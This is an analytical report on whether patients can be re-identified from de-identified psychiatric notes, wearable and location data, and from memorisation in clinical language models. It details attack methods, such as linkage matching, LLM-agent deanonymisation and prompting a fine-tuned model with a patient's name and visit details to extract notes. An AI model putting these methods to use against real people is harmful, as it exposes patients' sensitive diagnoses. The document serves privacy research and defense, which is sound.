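The score for predicting a patient's borough is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Suppose the model sees notes about two patients, one from Brooklyn and one from elsewhere. The AUC for Brooklyn is the chance that it rates the Brooklyn patient as more likely to live there, and the overall score averages this across the boroughs. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. The model scored 82.78 on the original notes, 78.35 on the de-identified notes, and 58.57 when it saw only the diagnosis.

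Removing the identifiers lowered the score by only 4.43 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that the vast majority of the risk comes from text that hospitals consider safe to share, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. An address gives the borough, so a score of only 82.78 on the original notes suggests that many of them contained no address, or that the model used addresses badly.

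Missed identifiers may also account for part of the 78.35 score. Philter missed about 9% of the identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes, but under 1% of those in the discharge summaries. NYU Langone has three sites, and a leftover clinic name could reveal the borough. The test that used only the diagnosis largely avoids this problem, but its score of 58.57 is only modestly better than guessing.

### From six predictions to one person

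To name a patient, the attacker searches a database for everyone who matches the predictions, then picks one of them at random. The attack succeeds only if the patient is in the matching group and the attacker picks the right member of it:

risk = chance that the group includes the patient × (1 ÷ number of people in the group)

For example, if the group includes the patient 17% of the time and has 50 members, the risk is 0.17 × 1/50, or 0.34%. The attacker can widen the search, say by accepting the two most likely boroughs instead of one. This makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also larger, so when the patient is in it, a random pick is more likely to be wrong.

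Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of these settings and found that the highest risk was 0.34%, or about one patient in 294. As a baseline, an attacker who ignored the note and always guessed the most common answers succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, or about once in 11,000 attempts. The model did about 37 times better. They estimated that, at a risk of 0.34%, an attacker could identify roughly 170 people in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV, which they put at 50,920 adult patients.

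### Is 0.34% too high or too low?

Several assumptions make the 0.34% figure too high for most real attackers. The experiment gives the attacker a database of every patient, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. They suggest that real attackers could use voter lists, which give names, addresses, birth dates and sex. But the experiment also matched patients on the month of the note and the type of insurance, which voter lists don't contain. To match on those, an attacker would need records closer to a hospital's or insurer's own, perhaps from an earlier breach. The figure is also the best result from many settings, and a real attacker might not know which setting works best.

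The estimate of 170 people may also be too high. The researchers ran the attack on about 17,000 patients. If the database held only those patients, as the very low baseline suggests, a database three times as large would produce groups about three times as large, and the chance of picking the right person would fall by about two-thirds. The expected number of people identified would therefore stay near 58 instead of rising to 170.

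The same objection applies more strongly to another of their estimates, that accepting a 0.34% risk means exposing more than 800,000 of the 278 million Americans who live in cities. To expose that many people, attackers would need separate, complete patient lists for thousands of groups the size of the one in the experiment.

Other features of the experiment make the figure too low. If a note mentioned a divorce and a brother with a drinking problem, a real attacker might rule out 45 of the 50 people by searching social media, instead of picking from all 50 at random. The experiment also used BERT, which is tiny by current standards.

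Newer AI systems can identify anonymous people by piecing together clues. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on a task based on Netflix film ratings with the names removed. With the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), agents given only an anonymous online profile searched the web and worked out who might be behind it.

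Neither experiment used clinical notes, and the second involved people who had written about themselves online. Many patients have never described their illness in public. A woman who has posted on a forum about her divorce and taking lithium is at more risk, because an agent could match her posts to her psychiatrist's note. The experiments also didn't measure how often such matching would succeed, so 0.34% is a poor guide to what a capable agent could do with a leaked file.

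### The DIRI experiment

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, obtained a much higher figure by matching notes to people directly. They used records of heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. One language model converted each redacted note into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each patient's profile, which could include a birth date, an address and a medical record number. Training brought each note's numbers closer to those of the right patient. The system then chose the best-matching profile for each new note.

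The system matched 9% of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand people, even after the most effective of three de-identification programs had masked more than 20% of the text. Its models were small, with fewer than 130 million parameters each.

The team chose notes that contained many identifiers. An early version, which used the first note on file for each patient and gave the model shorter passages to read, identified only 5%. The attacker in this experiment also has detailed profiles of the patients. The 9% is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ordinary notes.

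DIRI also doesn't separate matches based on identifiers the masking software missed from matches based on details it was allowed to leave in. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes came from combinations of ordinary details. In one case, the system identified someone from age, sex and city of origin, because nobody else in the database shared all three. But Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove cities, so that match depended on a detail the masking software should have removed.

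### Psychiatric notes

Most of the evidence comes from outside psychiatry. The software tests used notes from cancer care, intensive care and rheumatology, among others, and there are no separate psychiatry results for either attack. Patients are probably easier to identify from psychiatric notes than from most others, because psychiatric notes describe quarrels, jobs and relatives at length, but nobody has reliably measured the difference.

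*Anonpsy* (2026) provides some direct evidence. Five psychiatrists compared psychiatric case histories with rewritten versions and rated the risk that someone would recognise the patient, on a scale where 3 means a knowledgeable insider might suspect it is the same patient and 5, the maximum, means "very high risk". In one illustrative case, a language model had removed the explicit identifiers but kept the course of the illness. The psychiatrists scored this version 3 or 4, and one called it "more of a paraphrase". The Anonpsy system produced another version that changed the distinctive parts of the story but kept the psychiatric pattern, and all five thought it was harder to recognise.

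This is a small study, and the raters had the original to compare, so it doesn't show that a stranger could name the patient. It is consistent with the risk that a cousin or former colleague who already knows the story could recognise the patient without a database. Changing the story protects the patient from such people, but a researcher studying how divorce affects relapse can't use a note in which the divorce is invented.

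### How much risk is acceptable?

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues cite a case of anyone other than a researcher naming a patient from de-identified notes. Researchers also carried out the best-known linkage attacks on health records. In a later study of Washington State hospital data, described by Palacios and colleagues, Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records, but those records were tables, not notes.

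The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring. Criminals can often steal records that still have names on them, as the Vastaamo attacker did, which is easier than identifying patients from notes without names. But an employer or insurer that identified a patient would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the patient might never learn why a job offer fell through.

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how much risk to accept. HIPAA's Expert Determination standard allows a "very small" risk without giving a number. Morris and colleagues use 1% as an example of a limit, which a risk of 0.34% would meet. In their data, applying the 1% limit would mean masking more than a fifth of the text. Jiang and colleagues reply that statistics can't determine how much risk is acceptable, particularly for patients who have rare histories or don't know about the risk. They want hospitals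 to tell patients that de-identification lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and to control access more strictly when the risk is higher.

The average risk of re-identification is a poor basis for deciding whether to share notes. An average of 0.34% can include thousands of patients whom nobody could identify and a few whom an attacker could name almost at once. Demanding zero risk would rule out sharing useful notes, since, as the legal scholar Paul Ohm put it, data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". A better approach is for the hospital to look for the patients most at risk. It already holds the profiles that a DIRI-style attack needs, so it can run the attack on its own notes before sharing them and hold back any that lead to a single person.

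## Can people be identified from phone and wearable data?

A psychiatric note can identify a patient because it describes events in their life. A wearable's record of steps, sleep or heartbeats contains only numbers, but it can also identify someone because people have regular patterns that they don't notice and can't easily change.

Suppose a nurse who works nights wears a fitness tracker. She sleeps from nine in the morning until three, walks 14,000 steps a shift and has a resting pulse of 52. Many people share one of these traits, but few share all three, and a month of minute-by-minute data contains thousands of such details. The data also reflects the length of her stride, the swing of her arms and the shape of her heartbeat, which all differ from person to person.

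None of this reveals the nurse's name. To identify her, someone needs a second recording labelled with her name, perhaps from an employer's wellness programme or a running app where she posts her workouts. They can then search for the unnamed record that most resembles it, much as an attacker links a note to a patient list.

### Safe Harbor and body signals

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor list, a hospital must remove calendar dates, phone numbers, the watch's serial number and GPS coordinates, which count as places smaller than a state. The list doesn't include steps, sleep, gait or heartbeats.

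Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, the identifiers a hospital must remove include biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, and any other unique characteristic. A lawyer could argue that a heartbeat recording that singles someone out is one of these. The hospital could reply that the recording identifies nobody without another one to compare it with, and that reading re-identification studies doesn't give it actual knowledge that its own data could identify someone. A hospital could therefore probably publish a month of step counts, without dates, as de-identified data.

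### The Chikwetu review

Chikwetu and colleagues published the main review of the evidence in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023. Their search returned 17,625 studies, of which 72 met their criteria. They left out GPS because its risks were already clear. In 53 of the 57 studies that reported the share of people correctly identified, that share was between 86% and 100%.

About half the studies reported how long a recording they needed to identify someone, and the lengths ranged from one second to five minutes. In one study, 30 seconds of motion-sensor data from people typing was enough to identify members of a group of 34 with 99.2% accuracy. In another, ten heartbeats were enough to identify the right person in a group of 33 about 96% of the time.

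The reviewers concluded that the risk of re-identification "cannot be fully mitigated", MobiHealthNews reported. They still opposed blocking the sharing of wearable data, because failing to develop tools that could save lives might do more harm than re-identification.

The percentages come from small, closed groups. All but four of the 72 studies had fewer than 100 participants, and the largest had 421. The four larger studies got similar results, but every study started with a complete list of who was in the group, so the software only had to choose among known people. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for results from fitness trackers, presumably because matching two recordings doesn't supply a name.

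Most of the studies also collected their data in one session or over a short period, so they can't show whether a person can still be identified by their walk months later. That matters in psychiatry, where a depressive episode can change how someone moves and sleeps. Among participants whose health was reported, almost all were healthy. Because the review only included studies that demonstrated identification, it can't show how often attempts fail.

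### How accuracy falls as the group grows

Suppose software compares a named recording of the nurse with every nameless record in a dataset and picks the closest. Suppose also that each stranger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resembling the named recording more closely than the nurse's own record does. The software is right only if no stranger does:

chance of a correct match = 0.999 ^ (number of strangers)

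In a group of 30, there is a 97% chance that the software will not mistake any of the 29 strangers for the person recorded. With the same software and recording, that chance falls to 74% in a group of 300 and 5% in a group of 3,000.

Real accuracy usually falls more slowly than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that everyone is equally easy to confuse with others. The night nurse might be identifiable among 3,000 people, while an office worker with ordinary habits might not be identifiable among 300. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) measured how accuracy falls with group size, using records of people's phone apps. Five randomly chosen apps were enough to single out 45.9% of people in a group of 1 million, 37.3% in a group of 2 million and 32.1% in a group of 3.5 million.

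### Fifteen people with smartwatches

In *Slice it up*, Lange, Schreieder and colleagues tested whether people could be identified from their data in WESAD, a public dataset for stress-detection research. It includes about 36 minutes of data from each of 15 people, who wore a research smartwatch while they rested, watched funny clips and took a stressful test. The watch recorded pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement. The researchers cut a short sample from each person's recording, then tried to match it to the rest of that person's data.

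Researchers used dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one signal in time to fit another as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Their best version cut the recordings into slices as long as the sample. With samples of only 16 seconds, it matched all 15 people correctly.

This perfect score is less alarming than it looks because each sample came from the same session as the record it had to match, with the same watch on the same wrist. The researchers discarded only about 16 seconds of data next to each sample. They also reduced each 16-second sample to a single value per signal, which can't contain the shape of a heartbeat. The software may therefore have recognised a moment in the session more than a lasting trait of the person. Recordings made weeks apart would be a much better test.

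To test the attack on a larger group, Lange and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial people from the 15 real ones. The attack again scored perfectly, though it needed samples of about nine minutes. They consider this a conservative test because the artificial people resembled one another more than the real ones did. But data generated from 15 people can't show how much the data of 10,000 real people would overlap. The result on speed is more convincing. One processor core searched all 10,000 records in about two minutes.

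### A week of movement from 4,720 adults

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used real data from a far larger group, participants in a national American health survey who wore a motion sensor on the hip for a week. The researchers imagined an employer that has its staff's names, demographic details and activity data from a wellness programme, then receives a de-identified file from a healthcare organisation.

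Their software learned each person's activity from Monday to Wednesday, added up in 20-minute blocks, along with six demographic facts: age, sex, education, income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. It then tried to match the same people's records from Thursday and Friday. The results for the 4,720 adults surveyed in 2003–04 depended heavily on what the software had to work with:

| Information available | Adults correctly matched |
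| --- | --- |
| Activity in daily totals | 0.23% |
| Activity in 20-minute blocks | 5.9% |
| Age, sex and activity in 20-minute blocks | 32.0% |
| Six demographic facts alone | about 81% |
| Six facts and activity in daily totals | 87.0% |
| Six facts and activity in 20-minute blocks | 94.9% |

The 94.9% match rate therefore comes more from the demographic details than from the activity data. Activity data alone gave a match rate of 5.9%, which is about 280 times better than guessing but far below the rates in the Chikwetu review. Activity data is most useful to an attacker for telling apart people with the same demographic details.

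Na and colleagues say they used nothing that Safe Harbor forbids. They recommend combining many people's activity before release, but that would rule out any study of how one person's movement changes before a relapse. Their results suggest that removing some of the facts attached to each record would restrict research less. Removing four of the six facts lowered the match rate by more than sixty percentage points, whereas replacing 20-minute blocks with daily totals lowered it by only eight when all six facts were attached.

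### Location traces

Location is more revealing than movement because most people spend their nights at one address and their days at another. *From Coordinates to Context* (Phan and Le, 2025) tested this on StudentLife, a dataset from 48 students at Dartmouth College whose phones recorded their position every 20 minutes for a ten-week term.

Phan and Le reduced each student's day to a few simple statistics, such as average latitude and longitude. They then trained a model on some of each student's days and used it to identify which student each remaining day belonged to. The model was right 57% of the time when trained on a fifth of the days, and 73% when trained on four-fifths. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

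Replacing the coordinates with the time each student spent in seven kinds of place, such as home, school, shops and recreation, reduced the model's accuracy to between 15% and 25%. With raw coordinates and the smallest amount of training data, an attacker needed a shortlist of about five students to have an 80% chance of including the right one. With the categories, the shortlist grew to about 25, or half the group.

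Hiding where a dataset was collected gives less protection if people's movements are not also blurred. A Japanese dataset of 100,000 people's movements concealed which city they lived in. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) recovered the location by matching the areas where records clustered to public population figures for Japan's ten largest cities. This did not identify anyone by name, but someone who knows the real location can start looking for people's homes and workplaces.

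### Foundation models for wearables

A foundation model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and developers adapt it to many tasks. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) describes one trained on tens of millions of participant-weeks of behavioural data from wearables. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) used another, trained on 40 million person-hours of Fitbit data. For each participant, the model condensed many days of minute-by-minute readings of 26 signals into one list of 384 numbers, called an *embedding*.

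These studies tested health prediction, not re-identification. But the DIRI experiment matched notes to patients by comparing similar lists of numbers, so an attacker might be able to match wearable embeddings to people in the same way. Until researchers have tested how well embeddings identify people, it would be safer for custodians to protect them as strictly as the original recordings, even though they look nothing like a heartbeat or a night's sleep.

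Individual differences also matter for health tasks such as stress detection. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) adapted models to individual wearers in the WESAD dataset. One of the adapted models detected stress with about 66% accuracy in one person and almost 100% in another. Removing everything personal from the signals may therefore discard information that a stress detector needs.

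### How GLOBEM limits what it releases

The GLOBEM dataset is a good example of a cautious release. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes data from 497 undergraduates at the University of Washington, collected for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some took part in more than one year, for a total of 705 person-years. An app recorded their location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded their steps and sleep. They also answered questions on topics including depression, loneliness and discrimination. In an average year, about 40% had at least mild depressive symptoms at the end of term.

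Each student appears only as a code, so users can't see her name, but researchers also can't connect her sleep to her grades or later medical records. The code keeps all of a student's days together. Researchers need this to follow her mood through the term, but it would also help an attacker identify her.

Xu and colleagues supply GLOBEM's demographic details only to researchers who send them a clear plan. Na and colleagues' results suggest that this restriction is one of the dataset's most valuable protections. But it also makes it harder to check whether a depression detector works worse for Black students than for white students.

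GLOBEM contains computed features instead of raw signals. A user sees how many minutes a student spent at home, how far she travelled and how many different people she called, but no coordinates or phone numbers. Nobody can look up her address, and the friends whose phones were near hers appear only in counts. But researchers also can't create new measures from the raw data, such as time spent near bars, or study which friend she turns to in a crisis. Nor can they use GLOBEM to train a foundation model on raw sensor signals.

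The dates are shifted by a random number of whole weeks. A Tuesday stays a Tuesday and events stay in order, so a researcher can still compare weekdays with weekends. An attacker who knows that a student rang home at 2am on 14 April can't simply look up that night. The shift also prevents researchers from reliably telling how students reacted to a particular storm, election or campus death.

GLOBEM is available only through PhysioNet's credentialed access, on much the same terms as MIMIC. This keeps out anonymous downloaders and lets PhysioNet hold users responsible, but it doesn't make the records any harder to match to a person. It also excludes people who can't get credentials and rules out using most hosted models on the data.

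The remaining features still distinguish students far better than chance. In the paper that introduced the dataset, Xu and colleagues trained a simple model to identify which of the 705 person-years data came from. It was right 7.7% of the time after training on one day per person, 26.2% after ten days and 46.3% after 50, compared with 0.14% for guessing. Rescaling the features to each person's usual range made little difference.

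They ran this test to show how much people differ, not to simulate an attack. A real attacker would need weeks of named data on the same student from the same term. A company that holds her location history might have that, and could compute many of GLOBEM's features with free software. In *Where You Are Is Who You Are*, Naini, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2015) found that simple counts of people's calls, web browsing or locations could identify a large fraction of them. The accuracy depended mainly on how long the recording lasted, how many people were in the dataset and how detailed the data were. GLOBEM reduces the detail, but its long recording (ten weeks) and small group (497 people) make identification easier.

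### What noise and coarser data cost

Lange and colleagues also tested adding random noise to the WESAD signals as a defence. They measured stress detection with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. A small amount of noise lowered the score only from 0.88 to 0.87. With more noise, it fell to 0.71, while the best attack's success rate fell from 100% to 25%, or 42% if the attacker knew which sensors to rely on. Random guessing among 15 people would succeed about 7% of the time. Adding enough noise to reduce the attacks' success rate to 12–16% made the stress detector useless.

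Adding random noise substantially reduces accuracy and gives only partial protection. An attacker can also average out the noise over a long recording, so the same amount of noise might protect a ten-week study less than a 36-minute one. Unlike differential privacy, this method sets no mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn.

Models seem to lose little accuracy when they use coarser location data. Phan and Le detected stress with 67% accuracy using only time-based features and the kinds of places students visited. Adding class schedules, deadlines and the number of places visited raised accuracy to 68%. An earlier model that used raw GPS data had reached 61%. For this task, at least, knowing what kind of place a student was in and for how long was as useful as knowing the exact location.

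The 67% accuracy may be an overestimate, however, because the training and test data included different days from the same students. A model that can recognise a student can use her stress last week to predict her stress today. When Phan and Le tested the model on students it had never seen, accuracy fell to 62%, with or without the extra features.

The depression detectors that Xu and colleagues tested on GLOBEM had the same problem to a greater degree. When trained on earlier weeks from the same students, the best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. When detectors were trained on three years of data and tested on the fourth, the best reached only 54.7%. Some of the apparent value of detailed sensor data may therefore come from recognising the person. Before rejecting coarser data for lowering accuracy, a custodian should measure how much accuracy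 falls for people the model has never seen.

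## Do trained models reveal the records they learned from?

Like the GLOBEM depression detectors, a model trained on hospital records may retain information about the people in its training data. A hospital that never shares its records may still let outsiders use a model trained on them, so it matters whether those outsiders can extract patients' details from the model. Whether they can depends heavily on the kind of model, the kind of record and what the attacker already knows.

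### Recall and inference

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, and someone enters into it that a particular 41-year-old woman takes sertraline, an antidepressant. The model predicts that she has depression. This is *generalisation*, because doctors often prescribe sertraline for depression and the model learned that pattern from thousands of patients. It would make the same prediction about a woman whose record was not in its training data.

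Suppose the person enters only her age, a sprained wrist and a flu jab, and the model still predicts depression with confidence. Those facts have little to do with depression, so the model may be reproducing something it retained from her file, which would be memorisation.

Either prediction could embarrass her, but only memorisation depends on her record having been in the training data.

It is hard to tell from a single prediction whether a model has memorised a patient's record or learned a general pattern, because a fact that seems irrelevant may be part of a real pattern. It is better to compare the model's predictions for patients in the training data with those for similar patients whom the hospital left out. If the model predicts depression equally well for both groups, its success comes from general patterns.

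### Three attacks

In an *extraction attack*, the attacker tries to make the model reproduce part of a training record. Usually the attacker enters the beginning of a record and checks whether the model's continuation matches the rest.

In a *membership inference attack*, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to predict records they were trained on slightly better than new ones, so the attacker enters a record and measures how well the model predicts it. The attacker already has the record, but if the model was trained only on records from an addiction clinic's patients, a successful attack also reveals that the person went there.

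In an *attribute inference attack*, an attacker who knows part of someone's record, such as their age and some test results, uses the model to guess a missing detail, such as a diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tried membership inference on Llemr, a language model that answers questions about records from MIMIC-IV. They tested the attack on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's training data and 10,000 from outside it. Its AUC was 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5. When allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the outside pairs, the attack caught only 1.46% of the training pairs, so an attacker would learn almost nothing about a typical patient this way.

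### Predicting psychiatric diagnoses from hospital codes

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested attribute inference on EHRMamba2, another model trained on MIMIC-IV. The model reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, and generates possible next codes. The researchers entered part of a patient's history, leaving out any code directly related to the condition they were looking for, then generated many continuations and counted how often the condition appeared.

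The mental-health category included schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and anorexia, but not depression. About 6% of patients had one of these diagnoses. With demographic details alone, the AUROC was 0.604. It rose to 0.669 with the first 10 codes of a patient's history, 0.681 with 20 and 0.724 with 50.

This rise doesn't prove that the model memorised anyone. A psychiatrist would also guess better from 50 entries than from a patient's age alone, because the entries can contain indirect clues, such as the kidney and thyroid tests that doctors order for people taking lithium. Tonekaboni and colleagues give no matching AUROC for patients outside the training data, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.724 comes from generalisation alone.

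The researchers also looked at individual predictions. For one patient, the model generated an HIV diagnosis in more than 30% of continuations after a test showed very few CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. They judged this sensible reasoning, since HIV patients often have low counts. For a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls and soon went home, the model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. They considered this a failure because they saw no relevant clue. But heavy drinkers often fall, so the model may have been generalising in this case too.

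To investigate such cases, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the patient's age. If a prediction disappears when the age changes from 48 to 49, the model may have tied it to one person. In two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed much the same at nearby ages. The model became less likely to predict alcohol abuse at older ages, which could simply reflect a pattern across many patients.

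Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that "there is very little risk of harm" if an attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone who already has that much of a patient's file has little need to attack a model for more. Her point is good, but it reassures patients only if attacks with less information fail.

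### Comparing training patients with strangers

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) provided the missing comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a similar but separate model on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and kept other patients out of the training data. They then chose 300 training patients and 300 unseen patients who had a diagnosis of depression.

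For each patient with a depression diagnosis, the researchers prompted the model with the shortest opening stretch of the record that distinguished it from every other record in the training data. The prompt therefore pointed to one person, but it was short enough to contain few medical clues and never included the diagnosis. They did the same for patients who had never been diagnosed with depression, matched to the first group on prompt length. They generated 20 continuations per patient, or 6,000 per group, and counted how many included depression.

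| Patients | In the training data | Never seen by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model can't have memorised patients who weren't in its training data, so generalisation alone achieves 16.8%. Patients with depression whose records were used in training scored no higher, so the attack found no sign that the model had retained their diagnoses. The model generated the diagnosis less often for patients without depression, which suggests that even these short prompts carried some information about depression. That information was just as useful for patients outside the training data.

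Stibbe and colleagues caution that this result doesn't rule out memorisation. The prompts were deliberately short, and an attacker who knew more might do better. The model also generated at most 1,000 further tokens (the units into which it divides a record), but in about a third of the training patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after the 1,000th token.

A separate test with longer prompts partly addresses the first concern. The researchers entered up to 400 tokens of a record and checked how many of the next 100 the model reproduced. The model reproduced more tokens for all patients when given more context, and the rate for patients in the training data ended up only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher than for unseen patients.

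### Planting random labels

Even a careful comparison can miss memorisation if the model would have predicted the right answer anyway. Stibbe and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same records after adding a *canary*, an artificial detail planted to test whether a model retains it. They added a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. A medical history cannot predict a random label, so a model that recovers the labels better than chance must have memorised them.

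The model's AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, the same as guessing, for unseen patients. The researchers had assigned both groups' labels at random, so the model had memorised a little of its training data.

A weak result like this could also mean that the test doesn't work. To check, the researchers deliberately *overfitted* a model, training it for so long on only 1,000 patients that it learned those particular records instead of general patterns. The model recovered its training patients' labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other patients, so the test can detect strong memorisation. A companion paper, *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026), reports that an overfitted model of this kind also reproduced the training patients' medical events almost perfectly when given enough of the preceding record.

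The companion paper warns that an average can hide a few badly exposed patients. If the large model had memorised 100 patients' labels perfectly and guessed everyone else's, its AUROC would have risen only from 0.5 to about 0.5004. When the researchers checked individual predictions, they found that the model gave the correct label a probability above 75% for just one of the 228,508 training patients, and gave the wrong label a probability that high for one other.

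This is fairly strong evidence that the model did not firmly retain a random label for even a small group. It is weaker evidence about diagnoses, because each label appeared only once in a record, while a hospital may note a long-term illness at every visit.

### Names in clinical notes

Models trained on notes could reveal more than those trained on codes, because notes contain names and whole sentences about a patient's life. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*. They took notes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston collection, and replaced the markers for patients' names with invented names. They then trained BERT on the notes and tried to recover the conditions of 27,906 patients from their names.

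In one test, researchers gave BERT a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with", followed by a blank, and checked which conditions it ranked highest. The basic model's AUC was 0.61 for diagnoses in the hospital's codes. Ranking conditions by how common they were, without using BERT or the patient's name, scored 0.93. Adding the patient's name to every sentence before training raised BERT's score only to 0.62. The researchers also tried to tell which names had been in the notes, and did barely better than chance.

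The attack was difficult because only 0.3% of sentences in the notes mentioned a patient's surname. BERT also fills in blanks instead of writing long passages, which makes it hard to extract training text from it. Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models that generate text might leak more, and they advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

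### Ten thousand records from Yale

Later work supports that warning. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 on 10,000 hospital records from Yale to list a patient's likely diagnoses. After fine-tuning, the general-purpose version's first diagnosis was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%.

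The researchers left identifying details in the records to see what the model would reproduce. They entered the opening of each record, had the model continue it, and looked for runs of at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that matched the original. With an opening of 50 tokens, the fine-tuned model produced a matching run for 2.3% of records, compared with none before fine-tuning. With 500 tokens, it did so for 28.2%, compared with 7.2% before.

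The 7.2% came from a model that had not been fine-tuned on these records, so those matches were presumably standard phrases or wording repeated from the prompt. Subtracting this baseline still leaves about one record in five.

Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers that matched the patients' records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Li and colleagues also counted the names of doctors and hospitals, so the total overstates how much the model revealed about patients. Without a count for the model before fine-tuning, it is unclear how many identifiers the model could have guessed or copied from the prompt.

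Reviewers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 98 sensitive details that standard definitions of identifiers don't cover, including 19 mentions of drug, alcohol or similar use and 2 of family trauma. De-identification software would leave most such details in place, so a model trained on de-identified notes could memorise them too. The reviewers also found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, but 23 of those were the patient's sex, which HIPAA's Safe Harbor doesn't require removing.

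Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a model trained partly on de-identified MIMIC notes. Given 50 tokens from a MIMIC-III note, it reproduced a matching run of 30 tokens 15.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the model it was built from. Someone without permission to use MIMIC could therefore get some of its text from the model, but would need part of a note to start with.

The Yale result doesn't contradict Lehman's, because the attacks differ. Lehman and colleagues prompted a small model with a patient's name, while Li and colleagues prompted much larger models with part of the patient's record. Ghassemi's objection also applies to the Yale test, since an attacker who has the first 500 tokens of a psychiatric note has already done much of the harm to the patient's privacy.

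### An appointment reminder as a prompt

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, again including Ghassemi, tested what attackers could do with less. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized language model, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices.

Knowing a patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children didn't help the attackers. They recovered sensitive diagnoses no better than chance and got very little text from the notes.

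But when the researchers entered the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained text copied from the patient's notes, on average from nearly three different notes. A relative could find most of these details in an appointment reminder. The attack identified patients who had had an abortion with an AUROC of 0.91, and patients with HIV with 0.82.

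To separate recall from inference, Ronaghi and colleagues set up groups of about 100 patients with and without each diagnosis, inside and outside the training data. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. If the model's predictions had been based only on age and sex, they should have been as accurate for patients outside the training data as for those inside it.

These details probably worked so well because notes in the collection open with them, making the prompt look like the start of a real note. About 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient didn't have, which reveals little. The researchers had also included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to study the people with the most to lose. A model trained on de-identified notes would be harder to attack this way because it would have no names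 or exact dates to connect to a history. The experiment still describes a realistic attacker, such as an abusive husband who finds his wife's appointment email.

### What raises the risk

A small dataset makes memorisation more likely. The overfitted model trained on 1,000 patients retained their labels almost perfectly, while the model trained on 228,508 retained very little, although the two also differed in how intensively they learned each record. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models trained on small hospital cohorts often show high memorisation. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) found the same pattern in models that generate medical images. More data and smaller models reduced memorisation, and overtraining increased it.

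Longer training also increases the risk, and stopping when the model is most accurate avoids only part of the increase. In the Yale experiment, memorisation by a medical version of Llama 3 rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while its diagnoses were still improving. Accuracy peaked at the seventh pass. By the tenth, accuracy had fallen, and the share of records with a 30-token match had risen from 7.5% to 11.6%.

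Repetition is a particular problem in medicine because clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve it, because near-copies also contribute to memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much as an exact one. A psychiatrist who updates the same paragraph about a patient's childhood at every visit may be adding dozens of near-copies to the training data.

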